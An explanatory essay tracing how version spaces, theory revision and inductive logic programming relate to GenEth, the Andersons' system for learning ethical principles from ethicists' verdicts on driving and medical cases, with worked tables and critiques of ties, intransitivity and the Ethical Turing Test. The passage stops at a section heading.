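# Theory revision and version spaces as forerunners of machine-learned ethical principles

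## Rules, cases and three older lines of machine learning

Version spaces and theory revision are two techniques from symbolic machine learning, in which programs store what they learn as readable rules. A program that uses version spaces keeps track of every rule that fits the examples so far. A theory revision program starts with rules that someone believes are roughly right and corrects them where examples contradict them. Researchers developed both techniques between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s for tasks such as interpreting chemical measurements and debugging computer programs.

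Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that weigh ethical considerations when they act, began using similar techniques later. Some of its systems learn an explicit ethical rule, or principle, from cases that human ethicists have judged. The best known is GenEth, built by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that principles on which ethicists agree should guide autonomous machines, and that a machine with an explicit principle can give a reason for choosing one action over another. But a principle learned from a handful of cases may well give the wrong answer in a new case.

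### A verdict that contradicts the principle

In the Andersons' example, a car can take over from its driver. There is an object ahead, and the driver steers into a clear neighbouring lane. The ethicist judges that the car should not take control.

GenEth records such a verdict as a list of duty differentials, which are integers that give how much more or less one action satisfies each duty than the other does. The duties that matter here are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The two actions score the same on collision and lane-keeping, but leaving the driver alone scores 1 on autonomy and taking control scores −1. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's gives (0, 0, 2). From this single case, GenEth learns the very permissive principle that one action is preferable to another if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

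Now a different driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and this time the verdict is that the car should take control. Taking control is better by 2 on lane-keeping and worse by 2 on autonomy, so the differentials are (0, 2, −2). The principle requires at least −1 on autonomy, so it does not rank taking control as preferable. Swapping the two actions gives (0, −2, 2), which meets the autonomy requirement. The principle therefore wrongly ranks not taking control as preferable, and it has to change.

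Under GenEth's next principle, one action is preferable to another if its lane and autonomy differentials are both at least −1, or if its lane differential is at least 1. The table shows the results of applying both principles to the two cases and their reversals. The collision differential is 0 in all of them.

| Comparison | Lane | Autonomy | Old principle | New principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
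| Clear lane: leave alone over take control | 0 | 2 | accepts | accepts |
| Clear lane: take control over leave alone | 0 | −2 | rejects | rejects |
| Weaving: take control over leave alone | 2 | −2 | rejects | accepts |
| Weaving: leave alone over take control | −2 | 2 | accepts | rejects |

A stricter principle, which the Andersons do not discuss, would also have worked. It requires a lane differential of at least 2, or else differentials of at least 0 on both lane and autonomy. Checked by hand against the table, it gives the same four answers as GenEth's new principle. The two differ on an action that gains 1 on lane-keeping and loses 2 on autonomy, which is acceptable under GenEth's principle but not under the stricter one. The two verdicts therefore do not settle which principles are still possible, which part of the old one was at fault, or how much of it should be kept. Computer scientists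 had worked on all of these questions, in other subjects, decades before GenEth.

### Clauses, proofs and errors

Most of the older work uses rules of a particular shape. A Horn clause, in the form that matters here, is a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. (Logicians call this form a definite clause, and count it as one kind of Horn clause.) An ethical example is:

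preferable(A, B) ← lane differential of A over B ≥ 1

The arrow means "if", and A and B stand for any two actions. A theory is a set of clauses. GenEth's new principle is a theory of two clauses with the same conclusion, because "preferable if this or that" means the same as "preferable if this" together with "preferable if that".

To prove a claim from a theory, a program works backwards. It finds a clause whose conclusion matches the claim, replaces the claim with the clause's conditions, and repeats this until only known facts remain. If a condition fails, the program tries another clause, and if every clause fails, the claim has no proof. For example, when the claim is that taking control is preferable to leaving the weaving driver alone, the clause with two conditions fails because the autonomy differential of −2 is below −1. The clause about lane-keeping succeeds because 2 is at least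 1. The proof therefore identifies the clause behind the answer. The Andersons consider this a main attraction of the approach, since a system can justify what it did by citing that clause and the cases it came from.

In GenEth a proof is always one clause deep. Theories in the older literature are often layered, so that the conclusion of one clause is a condition of another, and a wrong answer may come from a clause several steps away from the claim. Much of the machinery of the older methods exists to handle such errors.

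A learner needs examples of both truth and falsehood. In GenEth a positive case subtracts the worse action from the better one, as in (0, 2, −2) for the weaving driver, and its negative is the same comparison reversed, (0, −2, 2). One verdict thus supplies both. A theory is complete if it accepts every positive case and consistent if it accepts no negative one. Richards and Mooney (1995), in *Automated Refinement of First-Order Horn-Clause Domain Theories*, call a theory with both properties correct, and put the requirement in symbols. Write T for the theory, P for the positive examples, N for the negative ones and F with a subscript for the facts that accompany an example. Then T is correct if and only if

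T ∪ F_p ⊢ p for every p in P, and T ∪ F_n ⊬ n for every n in N,

where ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The half about P is completeness and the half about N is consistency. GenEth's old principle had both properties while the clear-lane case was the only one, and the weaving driver cost it both at once.

Correctness in this sense is relative to the examples, and it is sometimes impossible. If ethicists gave opposite verdicts on two cases with identical differentials, no principle written in terms of those differentials could be correct. Richards and Mooney set this problem aside by assuming that some correct theory exists for the examples at hand, which is a substantial assumption in ethics.

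The remaining idea is to order rules by generality. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *Version-Space Learning*, calls one hypothesis more general than another if the other implies it. For example, the ethical rule "preferable if the autonomy differential is at least −1" is more general than "preferable if it is at least 1", because any comparison that passes the second test also passes the first. Since a GenEth clause is a set of minimum values, raising a minimum specializes the clause and lowering one generalizes it. The ordering is only partial. Neither "at least 1 on autonomy" nor "at least 1 on lane-keeping" is more general, because each accepts comparisons that the other rejects.

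GenEth's old and new principles are related in this way, as the two weaving rows of the table show. Neither narrowing nor widening alone turns the old principle into the new one, because the new one adds a lane-keeping condition to the old clause, which narrows that clause, and also adds a second clause, which widens the principle as a whole. (GenEth reaches the new principle by starting again from the most general one with both cases, rather than by editing the old one.) A theory that accepts a negative case is too general somewhere, and one that rejects a positive case is too specific somewhere, so a method for repairing theories must be able to both narrow and widen them.

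### Three methods, 1977 to 1995

The oldest of the three methods is Tom Mitchell's. In *Version Spaces* (1977), he proposed that a learner keep a representation of all the rules consistent with the examples so far, and remove those that conflict with each new example. He discussed the method in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. His 1982 paper *Generalization as Search* treated learning more broadly as a search through rules ordered by generality. In the driving example, if the rule language could express both GenEth's new principle and the stricter alternative, a version space would hold both until a further verdict conflicted with one of them.

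Ehud Shapiro asked how to find the false clause in a theory that has given a wrong answer. In *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, Shapiro (1981) modelled his method on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. The learner's current theory is a conjecture that facts may refute. He implemented the method as the Model Inference System in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are sets of clauses. He also showed that, for a certain family of problems, the algorithm identifies the truth in the limit. This means that it eventually reaches a correct theory and never changes it again, though it may be impossible to tell when this has happened. Shapiro's *Algorithmic program debugging*, a 1982 Yale thesis that MIT Press published as a book, connected the method to finding errors in programs. The system relies on an oracle, meaning whoever can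 answer its questions about what is true, which for an ethical theory would be the ethicists.

Theory revision grew out of a more practical problem, the slow work of getting an expert system's rules right. Expert systems were the commercial hope of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and engineers wrote their rules by hand from interviews and textbooks. Theory revision starts with a theory that is already mostly right and looks for a small change that would make it fit the evidence. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, trace the logical side of this work from Allen Ginsberg and colleagues in 1988 to two systems of 1990, Ginsberg's RTLS and Dirk Ourston and Raymond Mooney's EITHER. Both handled only propositional rules, which describe each example by a fixed list of features. Richards and Mooney (1991), in *First-Order Theory Revision*,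 introduced FORTE, which could also revise first-order rules. These have variables that range over objects and the relations between them, as in "X is the father of Y if X is a parent of Y and X is male."

Richards and Mooney's 1995 paper gives the full account of FORTE. The system takes an incorrect initial theory, together with positive and negative examples, and should produce a "minimally revised" theory that is correct on those examples. The revision must be minimal because, as they point out, one can always get a correct theory by deleting every clause and writing new ones that memorize the positive examples. An ethical principle of that kind would list the clear-lane driver and the weaving driver and would not apply to anyone else. FORTE needs no oracle. Richards and Mooney used it to debug students' Prolog programs and to revise a model of part of the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control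 System.

### How the ideas reached GenEth

Inductive logic programming, a field named in the early 1990s, combined these methods. *Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994) describes it as the intersection of inductive learning and logic programming. It takes the aim of learning from examples from the first, and the use of clauses to express what is learned from the second. In the paper's example, you know that a grandfather is the father of a parent, that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is John's mother, but you do not know what a parent is. When you then learn that Henry is John's grandfather, you can reasonably guess that a mother is a parent. Nothing you knew entails this clause, but once you add it, you can prove the new fact. The field's central requirement is that what is learned be complete with regard to the positive evidence and consistent with the negative,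 as defined above.

Each of the older methods has a documented place in inductive logic programming. Muggleton and De Raedt name Shapiro among those who had been looking for a logical basis for induction since the 1970s. Richards and Mooney say that FORTE can count as inductive logic programming because of the clauses it works with, but they note that most of the field's systems only added clauses to a theory and did not correct faulty ones. Mitchell's contribution is more diffuse, but it can be seen in Gencol, a generic learning algorithm that De Raedt and Bruynooghe built on his 1982 paper. Gencol leaves the search strategy and the rule language open as settings, and different settings turn it into either Mitchell's version space method or Shapiro's Model Inference System.

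The field also developed an alternative to Shapiro's approach. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones's *Induction of Logic Programs* sorts systems for learning first-order rules into two families. Successive revision systems, including Shapiro's, take examples one at a time and repair the theory after each mistake. Researchers can often prove that these systems converge on a correct theory, but the systems need so much computation that in practice they suit only small numbers of carefully chosen examples. Separate-and-conquer systems, which proved orders of magnitude faster, take all the examples together. They find a clause that accepts some positive examples and no negative ones, set aside the positives it accepts, and repeat until no positives are left.

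By that description, GenEth is a separate-and-conquer algorithm. The Andersons' algorithm raises the minimum values of one clause until the clause accepts no negative case, removes the positive cases it accepts, and starts another clause for the rest. But GenEth works under the same conditions as Shapiro's method, in which experts supply a few carefully chosen cases one at a time and are available to answer questions. The convergence proofs belong to Shapiro's family of methods, whose algorithm GenEth does not use.

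The Andersons' 2014 paper does not cite the pioneers Mitchell, Shapiro, Richards and Mooney. For inductive logic programming, it cites a textbook by Nada Lavrač and Sašo Džeroski. It also cites Ross Quinlan's 1986 paper on decision trees, but mostly to disagree. The Andersons report that a decision tree learned from their driving cases yields a rule that covers fewer new cases and is harder to read. They cite a 2004 paper by Luc De Raedt and Kristian Kersting as a possible route to adding probabilities. The closest link to the pioneers is the textbook, which Mooney and Shavlik also cite for inductive logic programming when they connect that field to theory revision.

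So GenEth inherited ideas from the three older lines through the field, and there is no sign in the 2014 paper that the Andersons took its method directly from any of them. The omission is unsurprising, since Mooney and Shavlik concede that theory revision never had the lasting impact of some other research of its time and that many current researchers may not know it.

GenEth also uses only part of what inductive logic programming offered. Muggleton and De Raedt present first-order rules as one of the field's main advantages over earlier methods. The Andersons argue that ethical preference does not need them, and that a list of duty differentials is enough. In logical form, GenEth's principles are therefore closer to the propositional theories of 1990 than to FORTE's. A GenEth principle starts as a single list of alternatives, each a set of conditions. RTLS in particular flattened a layered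 set of rules into such a list, then revised the list to fit the examples.

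## How GenEth learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth's way of learning first appeared in MedEthEx, a program for one kind of medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, it advises the health care worker whether to accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) takes its ethical theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given conflict. The MedEthEx team wanted a procedure for this decision, so they had the program learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

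### Four verdicts in MedEthEx

MedEthEx uses three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Each action scores between −2 and 2 on each duty. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores 2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and 1 if something such as depression or false information has compromised it. Three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the team trained the program on four of them.

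| Patient | Verdict | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Refuses life-extending chemotherapy, wrongly convinced that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

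The numbers are duty differentials in favour of the verdict. From these four cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if its differentials are

- at least 3 on autonomy; or
- at least −1 on nonmaleficence, −3 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy; or
- at least 1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy; or
- at least 3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy.

Under this principle, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a large loss of benefit. The four clauses also decide the other 14 cases. This generalization is modest, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous in nine of the 18 cases and the first clause settles all nine.

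The simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight and choosing the action with the higher total cannot reproduce the four verdicts. If it could, the weighted sum of each row in the table would be positive, and so would the weighted sum of any rows added together. Twice row 2 plus row 4 comes to (0, 0, 2), so the weight on autonomy must be positive. Twice row 3 plus row 1 comes to (0, 0, −1), so the same weight must be negative. Anderson and Anderson say that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) proved formally in *MedEthEx* that linear weights are not enough, and they give this as a reason for using clauses in GenEth.

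### What GenEth records about a case

MedEthEx uses duties and scales that were fixed in advance. GenEth starts with neither and builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist.

The ethicist describes a case by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature has an integer degree in each action, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. GenEth then infers a duty for each feature from the verdict. If the feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, the duty is to maximize it, and in the opposite situation the duty is to minimize it. An action's score on a duty is the feature's degree, with the sign changed if the duty is to minimize. GenEth computes the differentials from these scores and generates the negative case itself.

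A principle has the form

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is preferable to action a₂, Δdᵢ is the differential on duty i, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound that clause j sets for it. A bound at the bottom of the duty's range has no effect, so GenEth leaves it out when it displays the principle.

Sometimes an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases that have the same features to the same degrees. The Andersons hold that if both verdicts are right, the description of the cases must be missing something. GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist either adds a feature that distinguishes the cases or widens a scale so that they get different degrees. This partly addresses a problem that Richards and Mooney assumed would not arise.

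It is only partial because the learner receives the differentials but not the scores behind them. Raising harm prevention from −2 to 0 gives the same differential as raising it from 0 to 2. An ethicist might well think the first improvement more urgent, and the two cases would not count as identical under the Andersons' definition, but no principle written in terms of differentials distinguishes them.

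### Learning from six driving cases

The Andersons illustrate GenEth with six verdicts on whether a car should take control from its driver. The first two concern the clear-lane and weaving drivers from the previous section.

| Case | Preferable | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
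| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

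The Andersons publish a step-by-step trace for the first four cases. After Case 1 there are three duties, and each differential can range from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with one clause whose bounds are all −2, which accepts every comparison. It then raises bounds until the clause no longer accepts the negative case, (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough.

Case 2 adds the negative (0, −2, 2). GenEth can exclude both negatives by raising the lane and autonomy bounds to −1, but the clause then rejects the weaving driver's positive case, (0, 2, −2). GenEth therefore adds a second clause with all its bounds at the minimum, and raises the lane bound to 1. A single clause could not work, because to accept both positive cases it would need bounds no higher than 0 on collision, 0 on lane and −2 on autonomy, and any such clause also accepts the negative (0, 0, −2).

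Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm but leaves the principle unchanged, because the existing clauses already give the right answer. Case 4 widens the ranges for collision and harm. The principle wrongly rejects its positive case and accepts its negative one, so GenEth now needs three clauses.

| Case entered | Bounds at the start of learning | Principle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −2, −2) | autonomy ≥ −1 |
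| 2 | (−2, −2, −2) | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1; or lane ≥ 1 |
| 3 | (−2, −2, −2, −2, −2) | the same |
| 4 | (−4, −2, −2, −2, −4) | lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ −3; or collision ≥ 1 |

GenEth added the new collision clause to cover the hay bale case, in which taking control is better by 1 on collision and by 4 on harm prevention. A clause requiring at least 1 on harm prevention would have fitted the four verdicts just as well, and most people would probably say that harm was the reason for the verdict. The choice of clause matters in Case 6, where someone steps into the road. Leaving the driver alone there has differentials (0, 0, 2, 0, −2) over taking control. These meet the bounds of the middle clause, including the very loose one on harm, while taking control does not satisfy any clause. The principle would therefore have let the car hit a pedestrian, even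 though it fits all four verdicts. The Andersons do not remark on this, though they say that a principle's answers on untested cases are provisional.

### A fresh start with every case

Whenever the ethicist enters a case, GenEth goes back to the most general principle for the current ranges and learns again from all the cases so far, as the middle column of the table shows. This is clearest in case 3, where the old principle was already complete and consistent with the new case included. A program that only corrected errors would have kept that principle, but GenEth went back to five bounds of −2 and learned the same two clauses again.

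In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had described MedEthEx as modifying an existing clause if it accepted a new negative case. They compared this to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases in light of each other. GenEth instead keeps the cases and replaces the principle. The old clauses affect the new ones only through the verdicts that produced both, so an answer that no recorded case determines may change when an unrelated case is added.

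### The final principle

From all six cases, GenEth learned five clauses. An entry of "any" means that the clause sets no effective bound.

| Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm prevention | Cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | ≥ 1 | any | any | any | 2 |
| ≥ 1 | any | any | any | any | 4 |
| any | any | any | any | ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| any | any | any | ≥ 1 | ≥ −1 | 5 |
| any | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 | 1 |

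The last column comes from checking each case against each clause. (The Andersons swap the last two clauses in their text, attributing Case 1 to the fourth and Case 5 to the fifth.) The principle accepts all six positive cases and none of the six negatives. In the Andersons' paraphrase, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

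The paraphrase is more sensible than the principle. Suppose keeping to the lane is better than swerving by 2 on lane-keeping but worse by 4 on harm prevention, perhaps because swerving would avoid someone. Keeping to the lane is then preferable under the lane clause, and swerving under the harm clause. GenEth treats two actions as equally preferable when each is preferable to the other under the principle, so the car may do either.

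Ties like this are the usual result. The ranges set by the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and the principle holds in both directions for 12,995 of them, or 71%. It never fails in both directions, so exactly one action is preferable in the remaining 29%. The count gives every combination equal weight, including many that would never occur on a road, but it does show that six verdicts leave many comparisons undecided.

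The collision clause also becomes redundant for these cases once the harm clause is added. The harm clause accepts the hay bale case by itself, so the collision clause could be removed without any loss of completeness or consistency. Keeping it has a drawback when an action is better by 1 on collision but worse by 4 on harm prevention, with all else equal. The five-clause principle then gives a tie, whereas without the collision clause it would favour preventing the harm. GenEth's procedure adds clauses until every positive case has one, and the published description includes no step for checking whether an earlier clause has become unnecessary.

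A bound can also be arbitrary. The last clause requires at least −1 on speed, although −3 would exclude the same negative cases, so GenEth's principle is not quite among the most general ones that fit. This may affect real answers. If a mildly speeding driver scores −1 on speed and taking control scores 1, the published principle favours taking control, but the two actions would tie under the looser bound.

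### Does the principle put actions in order?

A car deciding whether to take control needs only one comparison, but a robot with six possible actions needs a ranking. The Andersons say that a principle can define a transitive relation, meaning that if a is at least as preferable as b, and b as c, then a is at least as preferable as c. The relation would sort actions into groups of equal preference. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats the claim and adds that the system can choose any action in the top group.

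The driving principle does not define such a relation. The lane clause accepts the differential (0, 2, 0, 0, −2) and the harm clause accepts its reverse, so the two actions tie. Ties are harmless in a ranking if they are transitive, but here they are not. One example is three actions that differ only in lane-keeping and harm prevention, with scores of (0, −2) for a, (−1, 2) for b and (1, 1) for c.

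| Comparison | Lane | Harm prevention | Forwards | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | −4 | accepts | accepts |
| b over c | −2 | 1 | accepts | accepts |
| a over c | −1 | −3 | rejects | accepts |

The principle ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, but it ranks a below c. If a and b belong in the same group, and b and c do too, then a and c should also belong together, but c is clearly better than a.

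The same thing happens with a single duty. If three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on lane-keeping and are otherwise equal, each neighbouring pair ties, because the last clause allows a loss of 1, but the third action beats the first. The Andersons propose sorting actions by using the principle to compare them. If a sorting routine compares only neighbours and is given these three actions from worst to best, it will leave them in that order, with the worst at the top of the list.

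There is a remedy in this particular case. Say that one action beats another if the principle accepts the comparison and rejects its reverse. Working through the five clauses shows that this happens only when the winner is

- no worse on collision, lane or harm prevention;
- no worse on speed, unless it is at least 2 better on harm prevention; and
- at least 2 better on lane, autonomy, speed or harm prevention.

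If a beats b and b beats c, the combined differentials meet the same conditions, so a beats c. Clear wins therefore never form a cycle, and a system that compared every pair and discarded each beaten action would always have at least one action left.

The learning method does not guarantee even this, as MedEthEx shows. In the religious patient's case, accepting scores (−2, −2, 2) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order, and trying again scores (2, 2, −1). A hypothetical third action scores (0, 0, 1). Under the learned clauses, accepting beats trying again, trying again beats the third action, and the third action beats accepting.

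Any set of lower-bound clauses that fits verdicts 1 and 3 must produce the circle. The first comparison has differentials of (−4, −4, 3), which is verdict 1, and the second has (2, 2, −2), which is verdict 3. The third has (2, 2, −1), which is at least as high as verdict 3 on every duty, so any clause that accepts verdict 3 also accepts the third comparison. For the same reason, any clause that accepts the reverse of the third comparison also accepts the reverse of verdict 3. The circle cannot arise in MedEthEx, because its dilemma has only two actions. The ethicists' verdicts are still reasonable. They treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, but that depends on the level of autonomy, which differentials do not record.

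The eldercare robot that the Andersons later worked on chooses among six actions. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) print its principle, which has ten clauses and seven duties, in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*. Like the driving principle, it has the weakness that ties do not always carry over. If three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on keeping the robot ready for use and are otherwise equal, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. Liao and colleagues conclude that when the principle accepts either action over the other, there is no ethical justification for choosing between them. They do not discuss ties that fail to carry over.

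### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the system face the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists, including the project's own, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. There was no question on which a majority of them disagreed with it.

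The result is encouraging evidence of consensus among ethicists but much weaker evidence of learning. GenEth had trained on 17 of the 28 cases in the questions, about 60%. Since it fits its training cases exactly, its answers to those 17 repeat the verdicts it was given, and another ethicist's agreement shows only that the verdict was uncontroversial. The project's ethicist agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist, agreement is 95 of 112, or about 85%. Only 44 of the 140 answers came from an outside ethicist facing a new case, and the Andersons report no separate rate for those. Agreement on them could be anywhere from 61%, if they include all 17 disagreements, to 100%, if they include none.

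The Andersons suggest raising the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. That might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses, making the test less able to reveal a missing one. The test also does not check whether the answers fit together into a ranking, because each question involves a choice within one dilemma.

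Most of the dispute was over treatment refusals, the dilemma the team had built MedEthEx for. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues chose biomedical ethics partly because experts agree more there than in other areas of applied ethics. By 2014 the Andersons were describing this dilemma as so ethically sensitive that an autonomous system was unlikely to handle it.

### Later versions

The learner seems not to have changed since 2014. In a 2018 journal article on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson still use inductive logic programming and the Ethical Turing Test. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the approach to a simulated robot and a real one. Liao and colleagues gave the fullest later description in December 2018, and it matches the 2014 algorithm. The eldercare robot already had a decision tree that turns its perceptions into duty scores. Liao and colleagues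 added a formal description of the robot's knowledge, and a system of arguments built on it that explains why one action ranked above another.

Another group has used inductive logic programming in a way that does keep earlier rules. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a program that evaluates customer service conversations, starting with rules encoded from a company's code of ethics. When no rule covers a case, the program learns the missing rule and keeps the existing ones. This fills gaps in a theory but does not correct an existing rule that is wrong.

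## How version spaces keep every principle that fits the cases

Each time an ethicist enters a case, GenEth discards its principle and learns one replacement. Many other principles usually fit the same verdicts, and they may give different answers in the next case. Mitchell's method keeps every principle that fits, so it can distinguish answers that all of them give from answers that depend on which one a program happened to choose.

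Write H for the language of possible rules and D for the set of judged cases. The version space is then

VS(H, D) = {h ∈ H : h accepts every positive case in D and no negative case in D}.

The version space contains every rule in H that is both complete and consistent. A program could find these rules by listing all of H and crossing out those that fail, but most languages contain far too many rules for that. Mitchell instead stored only two sets of rules. The S boundary holds the most specific rules that fit, and the G boundary holds the most general. His textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* shows that a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is at least as general as some member of S and no more general than some member of G. One half of the proof, that every such rule fits the cases, is short. The rule accepts every positive case because that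 member of S does, and it rejects every negative case because that member of G does.

### Candidate elimination on five articles

Mitchell gave the name "candidate elimination" to his procedure for updating the boundaries. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates it with a program that learns which articles someone reads. Each article is described by four yes-or-no features: whether it is about crime, whether it is academic, whether it is local, and whether it is about music. The program can consider only rules that join conditions with "and", such as "crime and not local".

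At the start, S contains the rule that accepts nothing and G contains the rule that accepts everything. The table shows both boundaries after each article.

| Article | Read? | S afterwards | G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crime, not academic, not local, music | Yes | crime, not academic, not local, music | accept everything |
| 2. The same, but without music | Yes | crime, not academic, not local | accept everything |
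| 3. No crime, academic, not local | No | unchanged | two rules: "crime"; "not academic" |
| 4. No crime, not academic, local | No | unchanged | two rules: "crime"; "not academic and not local" |
| 5. Crime, academic, not local | Yes | crime, not local | one rule: "crime" |

A positive case widens S just enough to include that case. Article 2 has no music, so S loses the music condition and keeps the other three.

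A negative case narrows G just enough to exclude that case, and there may be several ways to do this. Article 3 is academic and not about crime, so a rule requiring "crime" and a rule requiring "not academic" would each exclude it. G keeps both rules because nothing yet favours one over the other. Any narrower rule must still be at least as general as S, or it would reject an article the person has read, so no rule about music enters G.

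A positive case can also remove rules from G. Article 5 is academic, so "not academic and not local" wrongly rejects it. A narrower rule would also reject it, and a wider one would accept a negative case that the original was built to exclude, so candidate elimination drops the rule.

Two rules are left, "crime" and "crime and not local". They agree on 12 of the 16 possible kinds of article and disagree only on local crime stories. The program can answer confidently about the 12, although it has seen only five. If every member of S accepts a new case, so does every other rule in the version space, and if every member of G rejects it, so does every other rule. When the rules disagree, Mitchell suggests either withholding an answer or taking a majority vote. The vote can serve as a probability if all the rules were equally likely beforehand, but that assumption would be hard to defend for ethical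 principles.

The order of the articles affects the intermediate boundaries but not the final ones, because the version space is the set of rules that fit all the cases. If S and G become the same single rule, no other candidates are left and the program can detect that it has finished. One more verdict, on a local crime story, would leave a single rule here.

If the person instead read an article about music and not crime, both remaining rules would reject it and the version space would be empty. This would mean either that one of the records is wrong or that the person's taste is something the language cannot express, such as "crime or music", but the empty space would not show which. Errors may also go unnoticed for a long time. As Mitchell's chapter points out, one mislabelled case removes the correct rule immediately, but the program can detect the problem only if later cases empty the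 space.

Mitchell first applied the method in Meta-DENDRAL and later used it to learn rules for guiding a search. He concedes that its poor performance on noisy data limited its practical use.

### When the boundaries become too large

Storing two boundaries helps only if they stay small. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, recalls his earlier proof that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even when every rule is just a list of conditions joined by "and". With rules of this form, S never holds more than one rule.

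Suppose, for example, that there are 20 yes-or-no features, grouped into ten pairs, and one positive case that has all of them. There are also ten negative cases, each lacking both features of a different pair but having all the others. To reject all ten, a rule must require at least one feature from every pair. The most general rules require exactly one, which leaves two choices per pair, so G contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. With twenty pairs and twenty negative cases, it would contain more than a million.

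The problem is harder when a case contains several objects. Haussler considers scenes with exactly two objects that have only yes-or-no attributes and no relations between them. Even then, both S and G can grow exponentially, and just deciding whether any rule fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance.

Part of the difficulty comes from writing G out. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, avoids this by storing S and a list of the negative cases. In the example with ten pairs, ten stored cases replace 1,024 rules. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, show that one can reason efficiently with a version space if and only if one can efficiently tell whether at least one rule fits the cases. The languages for which they make this possible include monotone depth-two formulas, such as an "or"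 of "and"s without any "not". A GenEth principle has this form if one treats each lower bound as a yes-or-no condition.

In some languages the version space is infinite. Kurt VanLehn and William Ball met this problem while studying how people learn arithmetic procedures. They wanted to find every procedure compatible with the examples a student had seen, and some representations of these procedures were equivalent to context-free grammars, sets of rewriting rules that generate strings of symbols. In *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars*, VanLehn and Ball (1987) show that infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of examples, because you can always add a rule to a grammar that fits so that it generates another string not among the examples. S and G are infinite too, because a grammar has endless variants that generate the same strings.

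To fix this, they keep only "reduced" grammars, which would stop fitting the examples if you deleted any rule. Only finitely many reduced grammars of a simple form fit a given set of examples. However, a new positive case can now enlarge the space, so S = G no longer means that learning is over. VanLehn and Ball note that the same restriction makes sense for rules joined by "or". GenEth's published driving principle would fail this restriction, because the clause about harm made its collision clause redundant.

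### What happens when rules may use "or" freely

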